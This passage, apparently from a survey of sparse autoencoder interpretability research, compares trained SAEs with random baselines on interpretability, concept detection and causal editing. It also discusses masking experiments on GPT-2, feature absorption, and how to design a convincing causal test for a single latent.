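Passing a causal test isn't enough either. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values:

| Test | Random versions | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
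| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A causal result therefore needs a random baseline. Seed tests can help, because dictionaries with independently chosen random directions would almost never match.

The masking experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that stable latents matter more to GPT-2's predictions than unstable ones. But the experiments tested whole groups of latents, so they do not show that any one latent does what its label suggests.

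The evidence for reducing absorption is more encouraging. Jin and colleagues compared four methods, and those with less absorption were also better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. With so few methods, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

A convincing test of a "starts with S" latent would involve switching it off on S words that were not used to find it and checking that the model makes more spelling mistakes on those words but not on words that start with other letters. The effect should be larger than that of an equally strong edit in a random direction. The survey also recommends comparing SAE latents with simpler tools, such as a probe trained on labels for detection, or a direction taken straight from the activations for control. Even if an edit succeeds, explaining the unedited model takes further evidence, because strengthening the latent might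 make the model write "S" even if it normally finds the first letter in some other way.
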